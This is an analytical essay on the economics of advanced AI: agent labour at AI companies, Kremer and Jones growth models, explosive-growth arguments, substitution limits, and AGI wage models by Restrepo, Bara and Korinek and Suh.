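About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Running day and night, that many agents would work as many hours as 126,000 full-time employees, while leading AI developers employ only thousands of researchers. If an hour of an agent's work were worth an hour of a researcher's, research would be moving many times faster than it would without AI, but Anthropic doesn't claim that it is moving even twice as fast.

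### Slow reorganisation as an explanation

A defender of the capacity forecasts can reply that output always lags behind a new technology. The defender can cite the computers that firms bought between the 1970s and 1990s, which raised productivity only after firms had changed how they worked and trained their staff. Demirer makes a similar point in Eastwood's article, attributing the delay to workflows designed before AI.

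Data from the company that He and colleagues studied give this reply some support. They estimated month by month that the gain was 1.51-fold three months after a developer adopted AI and 1.99-fold after nine, so a study that ended after three months would have missed much of it. The company also got around its shortage of reviewers by automating part of their job, so a bottleneck in one year's data needn't be permanent.

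Slow reorganisation is a less convincing explanation at the AI companies themselves. They have the best models, expert users and strong reasons to change their routines, yet most available estimates of the gain at Anthropic are below twofold. But agents that can do long tasks are new even at these companies. At OpenAI, agents worked fewer hours than people until June.

The reply can also be tested only if it sets a deadline. If slow reorganisation is the main cause, the earliest adopters' software releases should begin to catch up with their code output over the next year or two. If human judgement is the lasting limit, the amount of code will keep growing much faster than the amount of software people use. Either way, a lag weakens forecasts that economic output will take off as soon as machine computing capacity passes that of human thought.

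### Evidence that machine work had passed human work

Agents in OpenAI's research organisation already run for more total hours than its people work. But an hour an agent spends repeating the same mistake adds as much to that total as an hour spent solving a hard problem.

A better test is what MacAskill and Moorhouse call parity. AI would reach it if, with the same people and the same computing for experiments, it raised research output by as much as a second team of equal size would. By analogy, AI would reach parity in software if it caused output to double. The 1.46-fold gain in pull requests that He and colleagues found is almost halfway to a doubling, and the gain in releases that Demirer and colleagues found is less than a third of the way.

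Randomised trials would give the most convincing evidence. A company could assign similar projects to teams with and without AI agents, count every hour people spent on supervision and repairs, and ask outside experts to grade the results without knowing which team produced them. The experts would need to grade the work again a year later to catch faults that take time to appear. AI companies may be unwilling to take agents away from half their staff, but they could switch the agents off for randomly chosen weeks, or limit some teams to an older model.

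Companies could publish other useful data without running an experiment. The share of all attempted tasks that agents finish alone would show how well computing operations turn into work. Hours of human review per accepted result would show whether people still limit output. To measure value, the data would have to cover what customers use and pay for in many industries besides software. If output per human hour doubled across those industries, and trials showed that AI caused the doubling, that would be good evidence that machines were contributing as much as the people they worked with.

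## Economic growth when computing sets the number of minds

If machines could do everything a worker or a researcher does, an economy could add minds by building data centres instead of waiting for children to grow up. Economists had equations linking the number of minds to economic growth long before this seemed likely, and they need only one change to include computers.

### Kremer's loop

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains most of human history with a loop between people and ideas:

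- **More people find more ideas.** Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology therefore improves at a rate proportional to the population: growth rate of *A* = *c* × *L*, where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of people and *c* is each person's research productivity.
- **Ideas raise output.** Output is *A* × *L*^*a*, with *a* about two-thirds. It rises less than in proportion to population because the amount of land is fixed.
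- **Output supports more people.** Whenever income per person rises above a certain level, the population grows until income falls back to it.

Income per person is *A* × *L*^(*a* − 1). With *a* at two-thirds, this stays constant only if the population grows three times as fast as technology, so the population's growth rate is 3*cL*. A larger population therefore grows faster, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before, whereas in exponential growth every doubling takes the same time.

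Kremer's data fit this well until recently:

| Year | World population | Growth per year in the following period |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 125,000 | 0.0003% |
| 5000 BC | 5 million | 0.03% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% |
| 1700 | 610 million | 0.33% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% |

Across the whole period, annual population growth was about half a percentage point faster for each additional billion people. If that relationship held exactly, the population would double from 1 to 2 billion in 95 years, and the next two doublings would take 48 and 24 years. In Kremer's data, the first doubling took a little over 110 years and the second about 44. The third, from 4 to 8 billion, ended in 2022 and took about 48 years, twice as long as the relationship implies.

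A curve of this kind reaches infinity on a specific date. In 1960, three engineers, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, fitted one to world population and announced that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, though Kremer presumes they were joking.

The oldest population figures rest on archaeology and could be badly wrong, but Kremer gets nearly the same result from the years after 200 BC alone. The evidence also suggests that population drives technological progress, rather than technology speeding itself up and population following. For technology alone to explain the population data, its growth rate would have to rise eightfold each time its level doubled. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War without any such rise in its growth rate. Kremer also finds that among societies with no contact with each other, those with larger populations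 advanced faster.

A country with few people can still be rich today because it can use inventions from all over the world. When Kremer wrote, Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but was richer.

The loop broke because people can't raise children arbitrarily fast. Once the population was large enough, technology improved faster than the population could grow, so income per person began to rise. Rising incomes had meant more surviving children when people were poor, but they meant fewer as people became richer, partly because better wages and longer education made raising a child more costly. New ideas continued to raise output, but the extra output no longer led to extra people.

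### Jones's equation

Kremer's simplest equation fits the modern period badly even apart from fertility. It implies that technology should improve faster whenever the population is larger, yet productivity growth didn't rise after the Second World War while the population doubled. The economist Charles Jones proposed a more general equation in 1992. In the form that Kremer discusses, it is:

dA/dt = *c* × *L*^*m* × *A*^*p*

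The left side is the amount of technology added each year, and *L* is now the number of people doing research. The exponent *m* measures how much adding researchers helps. If *m* is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas, and if *m* is lower, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent *p* measures how existing technology affects the search for more. It is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, and negative if people have already found the easy ones. Kremer's simple model is the special case in which both exponents are 1. Jones argued that *p* is below 1.

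Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *L*^*m* ÷ *A*^(1 − *p*)

This rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at rate *n*, the top grows at rate *m* × *n*. If technology grows at rate *g*, the bottom grows at rate (1 − *p*) × *g*. Setting them equal gives the long-run growth rate:

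*g* = *m* × *n* ÷ (1 − *p*)

Long-run growth thus depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, while their number affects only the level of technology. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because research within the model produces the ideas, but population growth, which the model takes as given, determines the long-run growth rate.

The right values for *m* and *p* depend on whom *L* counts:

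| Source of the values | Whom *L* counts | *m* | *p* | Growth of technology per 1% growth in *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer | Everyone | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2% |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Researchers | 0.75 | −1.4 | 0.31% |

Kremer chose his values to fit 2% growth in technology with a population growing 1% a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes its values from a study by Bloom and colleagues, who estimated that research effort grew 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2015. Growth in technology over that period needed the number of researchers to rise much faster than the population, so each extra researcher appears to contribute less. The second row is the more cautious choice for predicting what AI researchers would add.

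If the number of researchers stays constant, *n* is zero and growth slows toward zero. With the values in the second row, a growth rate of 1.25% would fall to 0.31% after a century. Technology would still improve without limit, but more and more slowly.

Jones later showed that a shrinking population can end growth altogether. Suppose the number of researchers falls at a constant rate *d*. The research that all future generations will ever do then adds up to a finite amount, and technology approaches a ceiling. Starting from a growth rate of *g*₀, the equation gives:

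(final *A* ÷ present *A*)^(1 − *p*) = 1 + (1 − *p*) × *g*₀ ÷ (*m* × *d*)

If the number of researchers falls 1% a year and growth starts at 1.25%, the right side is 5 with the second row's values, and technology never quite doubles. With Kremer's values and a starting rate of 2%, technology a little more than triples. In this model, living standards level off while the population dwindles.

### Chips in place of births

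Computing changes the meaning of *L*. If AI systems can do the same work as people, the effective population is:

*L* = humans + computing capacity × efficiency

Efficiency here is the number of human equivalents that a unit of computing capacity can run. The loop now has these steps:

1. An economy spends part of its output on chips.
2. The chips run AI systems, which add to the effective population.
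3. The larger effective population produces more output and finds more ideas.
4. The ideas raise output per mind, so the same share of output buys more minds the next year.

This is Kremer's loop, except that new minds come from factories instead of families. Parents chose to have fewer children as they grew richer, but companies have no similar reason to buy fewer chips, at least while the chips earn a profit.

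*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) derives the condition for the loop to speed up. Suppose output has grown 1%, and the economy spends 1% more on research and on every input that money can buy. The research eventually improves technology by *r*%, where *r* is *m* ÷ (1 − *p*), and the extra inputs raise output by *b*%. Growth accelerates if *r* + *b* is more than 1, because each round of growth then causes a larger one, whereas if the sum is less than 1, each round is smaller than the last.

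Erdil and Besiroglu use an *r* of 0.32, also from Bloom and colleagues. While production still needs people, money can buy only machines and buildings, which account for perhaps 0.3 of output. The sum of *r* and *b* is then about 0.6, and the loop dies out. If money can buy workers too, *b* is close to 1 and the sum is about 1.3. The sum stays above 1 as long as *b* is above 0.68, so the result doesn't require that doubling every input exactly doubles output.

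A numerical example shows the acceleration. An economy has a constant population of 100 million people, who each produce $30,000 a year. A constant share of all minds does research, and technology follows Jones's equation with the values for researchers, starting from 1.25% growth. Each year, after replacing worn-out chips, the economy spends a tenth of its output on additional digital workers. Each digital worker costs $30,000, including the equipment it needs, and can do any human job.

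In the first year, output is $3 trillion, and the economy spends a tenth of it, $300 billion, on 10 million more digital workers. The next year, 110 million minds with slightly better technology produce $3.34 trillion, and a tenth of that buys another 11.1 million.

| Year | Effective population | Output per mind | Total output | Growth over the next year | Output with people only | Growth with people only |
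|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million | $30,000 | $3.0 trillion | 11% | $3.0 trillion | 1.25% |
| 10 | 275 million | $34,900 | $9.6 trillion | 14% | $3.3 trillion | 1.0% |
| 20 | 915 million | $43,400 | $40 trillion | 18% | $3.6 trillion | 0.8% |
| 30 | 4.2 billion | $59,700 | $253 trillion | 25% | $3.9 trillion | 0.7% |

Growth slows from the start with people alone, but with digital workers the growth rate starts at 11% a year and more than doubles in thirty years. If people bought digital workers but found no new ideas, the economy would grow 10% a year and reach only $52 trillion. New ideas therefore account for all of the acceleration and about four-fifths of the final output.

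The result depends heavily on the share of output invested. AI capital spending in 2026 is closer to 1% of world output than to 10%, and at $30,000 per mind, that spending would add only 1% to the number of minds in a year. Cheaper chips would make growth faster than in the table, but adding them to the model would count some progress twice, because the ideas that *A* measures already include better chips.

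In these equations, output eventually becomes infinite, as population did in von Foerster's curve. Some limit that the equations leave out, such as energy or land, would slow growth before then.

### How cheap a digital worker would have to be

Erdil and Besiroglu also ask whether growth could become explosive if nobody found new ideas. They call growth explosive when world output in a year is at least 30% above its previous peak, which rules out recoveries from a crash. At that rate, output would double every 2.6 years.

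Their second model holds technology constant and lets money buy digital workers at a fixed cost *k* each:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^0.7 × *K*^0.3

*L* is the number of workers, human or digital, and *K* is the value of all other capital. The economy invests a share *s* of its output. Growth is fastest if 70% of the investment goes to digital workers and 30% to other capital, matching the exponents. In the long run each worker then has 0.43*k* of other capital (0.3 ÷ 0.7 × *k*), and the growth rate follows in three steps:

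1. Output per worker is *A* × (0.43*k*)^0.3.
2. The new workers bought each year, as a share of existing ones, are 0.7 × *s* × output per worker ÷ *k*.
3. Substituting the first expression into the second gives a growth rate of 0.54 × *A* × *s* ÷ *k*^0.7.

For *A*, Erdil and Besiroglu use figures for the United States in 2019, when about 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital produced $20 trillion of output. These give *A* a value of about 2,340 and a growth rate of 1,262 × *s* ÷ *k*^0.7. The rate reaches 30% when:

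*k* ≤ $150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

| Share of output invested | Highest cost per digital worker for 30% growth |
|---|---|
| 10% | $5,600 |
| 20% | $15,000 |
| 30% | $27,000 |
| 40% | $41,000 |

Rich Western countries have often saved about a fifth of their output, and some East Asian countries have saved considerably more. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that enough hardware to match a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s costs $15,000, which is just low enough for explosive growth in an economy that saves 20%. If matching a brain takes 10^16 FLOP/s, the hardware would cost $150,000 and the economy would grow by about 6% a year, which is fast but far from explosive.

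The $15,000 figure seems too low. It is based on an H100 chip that costs $30,000, uses $30,000 of energy over three years and runs at 40% of a peak of 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Spreading the total cost over three years of operations gives roughly the price of running a worker for one year, but the model needs the price of adding a worker to the stock. With the same inputs, that price is about $19,000 for the chip alone or $38,000 with the energy, and the economy would have to invest 23% to 38% of its output. The peak speed used in the calculation is also twice the H100's usual 8-bit rate.

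Depreciation and investment delays raise the requirement further. The formula ignores depreciation, and Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if capital wore out at 30% a year, the necessary saving rate would double to 40%. They call the effect of investment delays minor, but in their equations an average delay of two years cuts growth from 30% to 21%. But the price of computing has been halving about every two and a half years, so a threshold that looks out of reach now could be easy to meet in a decade.

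The cost per digital worker is much lower when estimated from existing software than from the brain. At the New Carlisle data centre, an H100-equivalent costs about $50,000, including its building and power supply. If each chip-hour does 2 to 5 hours of human work, a chip running all week does the work of about 8 to 20 full-time employees, at $2,500 to $6,000 each. That is well below the $15,000 threshold, and even at $6,000 the formula gives growth of more than 50% a year. Actual growth has been nowhere near this high because the formula assumes digital workers can do every task, and these can do only some. The range of tasks AI can do is therefore a more important unknown at present than its running cost.

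Erdil and Besiroglu raise another objection themselves: if digital workers don't count as consumers, explosive growth in output requires each human to consume vastly more. In the numerical case above, output per person reaches $2.5 million a year. Adding people who work and consume is easier than finding 84 times as much for the same people to buy. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that most countries could multiply their output many times over by giving everyone the living standard of their richest residents, which would take resources but no new technology. They accept that the objection has some force, especially if AI can't speed up research.

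In all, they assess nine arguments against explosive growth, using fixed probability ranges. They put the chance that regulation would prevent explosive growth at 10% to 33%, because governments would have to coordinate for decades against very large incentives to defect. They give 1% to 10% to a lasting preference for human-made goods and services, and the same to the argument that earlier technologies, such as electricity and computers, never made growth accelerate. They reply that none of those technologies could replace labour in general.

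Overall, they think explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" (33% to 66% on their scale) if AI can do most or all of the tasks in the economy, and they consider anything below 20% unreasonable. They warn against adding up the probabilities of the objections, since one fact could strengthen several at once. For instance, if large numbers of AI workers turned out to be worth less than assumed in the models, companies would invest less and regulators would face weaker opposition. In their introduction, they also give about even odds to widespread automation and explosive growth both happening. That is a stronger claim because it includes the chance that such AI arrives at all, and the paper contains arguments only for the conditional one.

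### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse use Jones's equation to ask how much research effort would have to rise to produce a normal century's technological progress in a decade. They measure progress by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Growth of 1.25% a year multiplies it by about 3.5 over a century.

With *m* at 0.75, *p* at −1.4 and researchers growing 4% a year, the formula for long-run growth gives the 1.25% (0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4). Progress ten times as fast needs researchers to grow ten times as fast, or 40% a year. Technology would take years to reach the new rate, however. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore start with an immediate jump in research effort, large enough to make progress ten times as fast at once:

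total rise = 10^(1 ÷ 0.75) × 1.4^10 = 21.5 × 29 ≈ 620

This gives their figure of a roughly 600-fold rise. They estimate that without the jump, effort must about double every year, a rise of about 1,000-fold over the decade.

Both figures are somewhat low because the growth formula is meant for small percentages and becomes inaccurate at 40%. If research effort and technology grow continuously, effort must rise about 1,200-fold with the jump, or about 2,700-fold if it grows at a constant rate from the start. The required rise also depends on how early effort increases, and an immediate 250-fold rise, held for ten years, would be enough.

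This correction hardly affects MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusion. They allow for a 10,000-fold rise to cover shortages of laboratories and experiments. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows 5-fold a year after parity, which would pass 2,700-fold within five years. At the 25-fold rate they estimate for current trends, reaching that level would take about two and a half years. Even if effort only doubled each year, from 1 to about 1,000, the decade would bring some 80 years of progress. Large errors in the growth rate have little effect on the result because progress depends on research effort raised to a low power.

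The value of *m* is probably the least certain input. At 0.75, having 100 times as many researchers speeds up research only about 30-fold. One study that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite attributes half of this apparent waste to a fall in average ability as more people become researchers. Copies of an AI model would all have the same ability, so *m* could be closer to 1 for machines. The initial jump would then need to be only 10-fold.

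All this assumes that AI systems can do whatever human researchers do, and that nothing else holds research back. It also assumes that an equation fitted to research effort growing about 4% a year still works when effort grows a hundred times as fast. No economy has come near such conditions, so existing data can't show whether the equation would hold.

### Looking for the acceleration in economic data

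An economy approaching explosive growth should show signs of it before output takes off. In the working paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) defines a singularity as a boundary beyond which rapid improvement in computing and AI makes economic growth accelerate sharply. He argues that the key question is how easily information technology can replace conventional inputs such as labour, and proposes tests that use ordinary economic statistics.

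His tests inspired Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which lists six indicators. Five of them follow fairly directly from the models above:

- Businesses can easily replace labour with capital.
- Productivity grows at a rising rate.
- The share of income that goes to the owners of capital rises. Nordhaus's reasoning implies that it should approach 100%, since people would contribute almost nothing compared with machines.
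- The capital stock grows faster than output, because machines can do useful work without additional people to run them.
- Computers and software make up a rising share of capital.

The sixth concerns the make-up of productivity growth.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. According to a forum summary, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, his tests point to no singularity before 2100, and productivity growth was slowing, when an approaching singularity should have sped it up. A commenter counted seven tests, of which five failed and two suggested a singularity more than a hundred years away.

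The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has turned the indicators into a tracker that applies fixed rules to decide whether each one shows evidence of a takeoff and how strong the evidence is, then records the results over time. Using several indicators makes the tracker less sensitive to an unusual reading in any one of them, and fixed rules make it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. The lab warns that even a full set of positive readings would be consistent with explosive growth but wouldn't prove it was coming.

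Productivity growth no longer looks as discouraging as it did to Nordhaus. Fortune (2026) reports economist Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate that US productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its 1.4% average over the past decade. The estimate is high largely because revised data cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output kept growing at a healthy pace. One good year is weak evidence of a trend, and the figure doesn't show how much of the rise came from AI. It is also far below the double-digit growth in the models.

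Current investment may be a better guide to future growth than past productivity, because companies build data centres for the income they expect later. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates expected long-term growth of about 7% a year, with substantial risk around it. At that rate, an economy doubles in about ten years. This would be a dramatic change, but the rate is less than a quarter of the 30% a year that counts as explosive growth.

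Nordhaus's tests are better at showing that an explosion hasn't begun than at ruling one out for the next decade. How much warning they give depends on what drives the growth. If companies must buy digital workers at tens of thousands of dollars each, investment and the capital stock must rise for years before output explodes, and this rise would show up in the indicators. If better software lets existing chips do the work of many more researchers, little would show in the statistics until AI research effort was close to the human total. In the earlier example of 25-fold growth, machine research goes from under 3% of human research to more than half in a single year, and the effects would appear in national accounts only after the new ideas had reached production.

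## What limits growth when thinking becomes abundant

The models of explosive growth assume that machines can do every kind of work. Where people or raw materials remain scarce, the value of abundant thinking depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another.

### A thousand times as much mental work

Suppose an economy produces everything with mental work *M* and physical work *P*, and each earns half of all income at the start. A standard formula for its output is:

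*Y* = (½ × *M*^*q* + ½ × *P*^*q*)^(1 ÷ *q*), where *q* = (*e* − 1) ÷ *e*

Here *e* is the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *M* × *P*. Both inputs start at 1, so output does too. AI then multiplies mental work while physical work stays the same:

| Mental work | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Output at elasticity 1 | Output at elasticity 2 |
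|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times as much | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 times as much | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

If the elasticity of substitution between mental and physical work is 0.5, more mental work can never more than double output, and a tenfold rise produces most of that gain. Architects could design a thousand times as many houses, but the same number of builders would have to put them up. If the elasticity is 2, the shortage of builders matters much less, because people can spend their money on things that need mostly mental work.

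Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on output, though the ceiling may be high. At 0.8, it is 16 times the starting output, and a thousandfold rise in mental work brings output to about half that level. The ceiling also depends on the scarce input's initial share of income. If physical work had earned a tenth of income instead of half, output at an elasticity of 0.5 could have risen tenfold.

After the thousandfold rise, physical workers earn 99.9% of all income if the elasticity is 0.5, half if it is 1, and 3% if it is 2.

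### Tasks that resist automation

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this logic to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). It is a version of the Baumol effect. As some sectors become much more productive, spending shifts towards the sectors that don't, and these increasingly determine how fast the whole economy grows. Tadepalli explains in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that this is why Aghion, Jones and Jones emphasise full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

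The two-input example is too pessimistic in one respect, because it keeps everyone in their old job. If all the mental workers retrained as builders, physical work would double, and the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 would be 4 instead of 2. Tadepalli derives a general formula for the case in which people move freely to the tasks machines can't do, and machines do unlimited amounts of the rest:

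highest output ÷ output of people alone = 1 ÷ (1 − share of tasks automated)^(1 ÷ (1 − *e*))

Tadepalli uses it for research, but it applies to any production that combines equally important tasks in this way.

| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling at elasticity 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 times | 4 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 22 times | 100 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 460 times | 10,000 times | 130,000 times |

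Demirer and colleagues estimated the lowest elasticity, between AI-written code and the human work that follows it. The highest is the default in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model that simulates how AI could affect the world economy.

Incomplete automation therefore leaves room for enormous gains. At an elasticity of 0.5, an economy that automated 90% of its tasks could in principle produce a hundred times as much. But it couldn't keep growing after that without automating more, so long-run growth depends on how fast the remaining share shrinks. If that share falls 1% a year, the ceiling on output at the same elasticity rises 2% a year, close to the past growth rate of rich countries. Automation can continue at that pace for a century without growth accelerating.

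### An economy that grows with its chips

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, considers what happens if computers can eventually do all valuable work. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do every task with some finite amount of computing. The amount of each task that gets done is:

work done = human labour + computing used ÷ computing needed to replace one worker

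The computing needed varies by task and may be very large, so AGI in this sense makes it possible to automate everything, though doing so may not be worthwhile.

Restrepo divides work into "bottleneck" and "supplementary" work. Output can't grow indefinitely unless the amount of bottleneck work also grows indefinitely or an extra unit of it becomes infinitely valuable. Bottleneck work may include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. The economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work, and without the value of an extra unit rising indefinitely. He suggests that this may include crafts, hospitality and academic economics. He admits that the boundary will depend on what people want in the future.

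His main result is that chips end up doing all kinds of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. If only people did one of these tasks, it would become scarcer and more valuable as the rest of the economy grew, until it paid to move computing to it. Supplementary work may stay with people. Output then approaches:

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*) + *N*

*Q* is the economy's computing capacity, and *A* is the output that one unit of it adds. *H* is the computing needed to replace the people whose most demanding work is also done by chips, and *N* is what everyone else contributes.

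Extra computing raises output more after AGI because *Q* and *H* are added together. If output before AGI is the square root of computing times labour, doubling computing raises output by 41%, and each further doubling makes labour scarcer relative to computing. After AGI, if chips provide 99 units of capacity and people the equivalent of 1, doubling the chips raises output by 99%. In the long run, output grows as fast as computing capacity.

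Output grows even faster if AGI also does science. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a 0.31% improvement in technology for each 1% rise in research effort. At that rate, 10% growth in computing would give about 13% growth in output.

Restrepo concludes that AGI needn't cause a growth explosion, because that would require an explosion in computing. But he takes the growth of computing as given, so higher output never pays for more chips in his model. If the economy spent a constant share of its output on chips, higher output would buy more chips, which would raise output further, as in the models with full substitution, and growth would accelerate. The steady growth in his model therefore isn't evidence against an explosion.

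Computing capacity may also stop growing. Restrepo assumes it has no limit and cites an estimate that it could reach 10^54 FLOP/s. *GATE* sets a much lower ceiling of 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, or about 6 × 10^30 FLOP/s. Chips of the present type could reach this ceiling if they were as efficient as theoretically possible and ran on 1% of the sunlight reaching Earth. The total capacity of AI chips in 2025 would grow to this level in 21 years if it increased 2.5-fold a year.

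Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in their published reply, *Discussion*, that rare earth minerals and other scarce materials could limit growth however much AGI there is. They also doubt that computing will keep growing exponentially. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. AI chips have improved faster so far, by about 30% a year, but they face the same physical limits.

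### What an hour of work could be worth

In Restrepo's long run, nobody can earn more than the cost of the computing that could do their most demanding work. If one H100 equals one brain, an hour's pay can't exceed the price of renting an H100 for an hour. Rental prices vary between providers, and the table uses $3:

| FLOP/s per brain | H100s to replace one person | Highest hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
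| 10^13 | 0.01 | $0.03 |
| 10^15 | 1 | $3 |
| 10^17 | 100 | $300 |

At the $12 an hour that Milkweed assumed, every figure in the last column would be four times as high. Supplementary work pays less than the cap, because if it paid more, employers would use chips for it.

If an H100 could replace a software engineer, who costs $50 to $100 an hour, its rental price would not stay at $3 an hour and cap engineers' pay at that level. Employers would compete for chips, and rents would rise while engineers' pay fell. Today's low price is a sign that chips can't yet do most of what people do.

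Restrepo also proves that total pay in his model never falls below what people would earn in an economy without computing. If it did, a group of workers could earn more by setting up a zone without AI. So if one H100 could replace any worker, its rental price would end up at least as high as average pay in that computer-free economy.

The proof depends on labour and computing being the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land and energy, workers in the AI-free zone have to outbid data centres for them, and pay could fall much further. Restrepo accepts this but thinks the danger is limited, partly because AGI would help to expand the supply of both. Even then, he argues, the total income from wages, land and other scarce inputs would rise. But wages could fall while that total rose, which could leave workers who own no land worse off.

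Thompson and colleagues object that workers today already benefit from a partly automated economy, so a comparison with an economy that has no computers doesn't show that they would gain from further automation. They note that wages have fallen in the past when automation took over workers' most expert tasks.

Labour's share of income falls even if pay does not fall. It cannot exceed human brains' share of total computing, human and machine. At the crossing date, when machine computing equals that of all human brains, people could receive at most half of all income, provided that AGI exists by then. If machine computing then grew 2.5-fold a year, the limit would be 29% after one year, 14% after two and 1% after five. At the end of 2025, assuming 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, the limit was still above 99%, so it had no practical effect.

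How abruptly pay changes depends on whether chips or capable software arrive last. If AI can already do a job but chips are too scarce to use for it, pay adjusts gradually as the supply of chips grows. If chips are plentiful and only the software is missing, pay can drop as soon as the software works, because workers suddenly lose the last task that was protected from automation. Thompson and colleagues expect computing capacity to limit the automation of some tasks and AI's abilities to limit the automation of others.

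### If physical work is much harder to automate

Handling objects is often harder for machines than doing mathematics, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) builds this into Restrepo's model and finds that physical workers could keep a share of income for a very long time, or permanently if no amount of computing can replace them. Bara's change is to let the computing needed to automate some tasks be infinite. Bara describes this as relaxing an assumption that all tasks need the same amount, but Restrepo already lets the amount vary.

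In Bara's example, cognitive and physical work each account for half of output, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between them. Replacing an hour of human work takes 10^14 FLOP if the work is cognitive and 10^21 if it is physical. World computing capacity starts at 10^22 FLOP a year and grows 22% a year. Chips can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92 years. Between those two dates, labour receives about half of all income.

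Bara's introduction gives world AI capacity as about 10^22 FLOP per second, but the example mistakenly starts with 10^22 FLOP per year. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the starting figure is too low by that factor and should be about 3 × 10^29 FLOP per year. With that correction, chips can do all the cognitive work from the start and all the physical work after about six years.

The example also assumes only a billion hours of human work a year, which is about 500,000 full-time workers. That makes automation look far too easy. The next table corrects the units first and then replaces the workforce with a billion people working 2,000 hours a year each:

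| Version of the example | Years until chips can do all physical work, at 22% growth | At 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 92 | 20 |
| Units corrected | 6 | 1.3 |
| Units and workforce corrected | 44 | 10 |

The figures for compute per hour of work are also doubtful. If a chip-hour does 2 to 5 hours of mental work, as the estimates based on METR's tests imply, each hour of human mental work takes around 10^18 FLOP of chip capacity, about ten thousand times Bara's figure. The gap between cognitive and physical work would then be about a thousandfold rather than ten-millionfold.

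Bara's figure for physical work equals about 280 H100s per worker. At $3 per chip-hour, that puts the cap on a physical worker's pay at more than $800 an hour. On those numbers, chips wouldn't push down plumbers' pay for some time, but the dates are too sensitive to the inputs to be useful as a forecast.

The theoretical result also depends on the assumed elasticity of 1. If machines could never do physical work, output in Bara's model would still grow 58% a year at that elasticity while computing grew 2.5-fold a year, and physical workers would keep half of all income. At an elasticity of 0.5, output would level off and physical workers would receive nearly all income.

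### From computing power to the share of tasks automated

Restrepo describes where an economy ends up. Two other models are attempts to describe how it gets there by making the share of automated tasks depend directly on computing.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, break jobs into very small tasks and rank them by difficulty, measured by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. Machines can do every task below some level of difficulty, and that level rises exponentially as computing improves. The outcome depends on how many tasks are very difficult. Some work always remains for people if difficulty has no upper limit, but if the brain's computing capacity sets a limit, machines eventually pass it and can do every task.

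They simulate four scenarios with an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, starting with 61% of tasks automated:

| Scenario | What happens to automation | Output and wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks a year | Both grow about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Complete after 20 years | Growth reaches 18% a year; wages collapse before automation is complete |
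| Aggressive AGI | Complete after 5 years | Growth takes off earlier; wages collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Fast at first, then slow | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Wages collapse early because displaced workers crowd into the few tasks still left to them. With the model's initial capital, this happens once machines can do 82% of tasks. Wages then fall to the return on capital, almost two-thirds below where they began. More investment delays the collapse, because workers stay scarce as long as there are enough machines per worker.

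The 18% growth rate follows almost directly from the assumption that a unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year once machines can do everything. It also requires the economy to save 56% of its output, far more than the fifth or so that Western countries have often saved. The wage results seem more informative than the growth rate, since wages collapse under full automation however much people save.

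Growth in the business-as-usual scenario depends on how fast computing grows. Suppose the scenario's 2% annual output growth came from chips doubling in performance every two years, as they did under Moore's law. If computing instead grew 2.5-fold a year with the same mix of tasks, output would grow about 5% a year, which would be historic but not explosive.

*GATE* similarly links automation to effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. More effective compute automates no new tasks until it passes a threshold. After that, each tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks until machines can do them all. For example, if machines start with 10% of tasks and full automation takes 10^5 times the threshold level of effective compute, each tenfold increase adds 18 percentage points. If effective compute then grew tenfold a year, full automation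 would come five years after the threshold.

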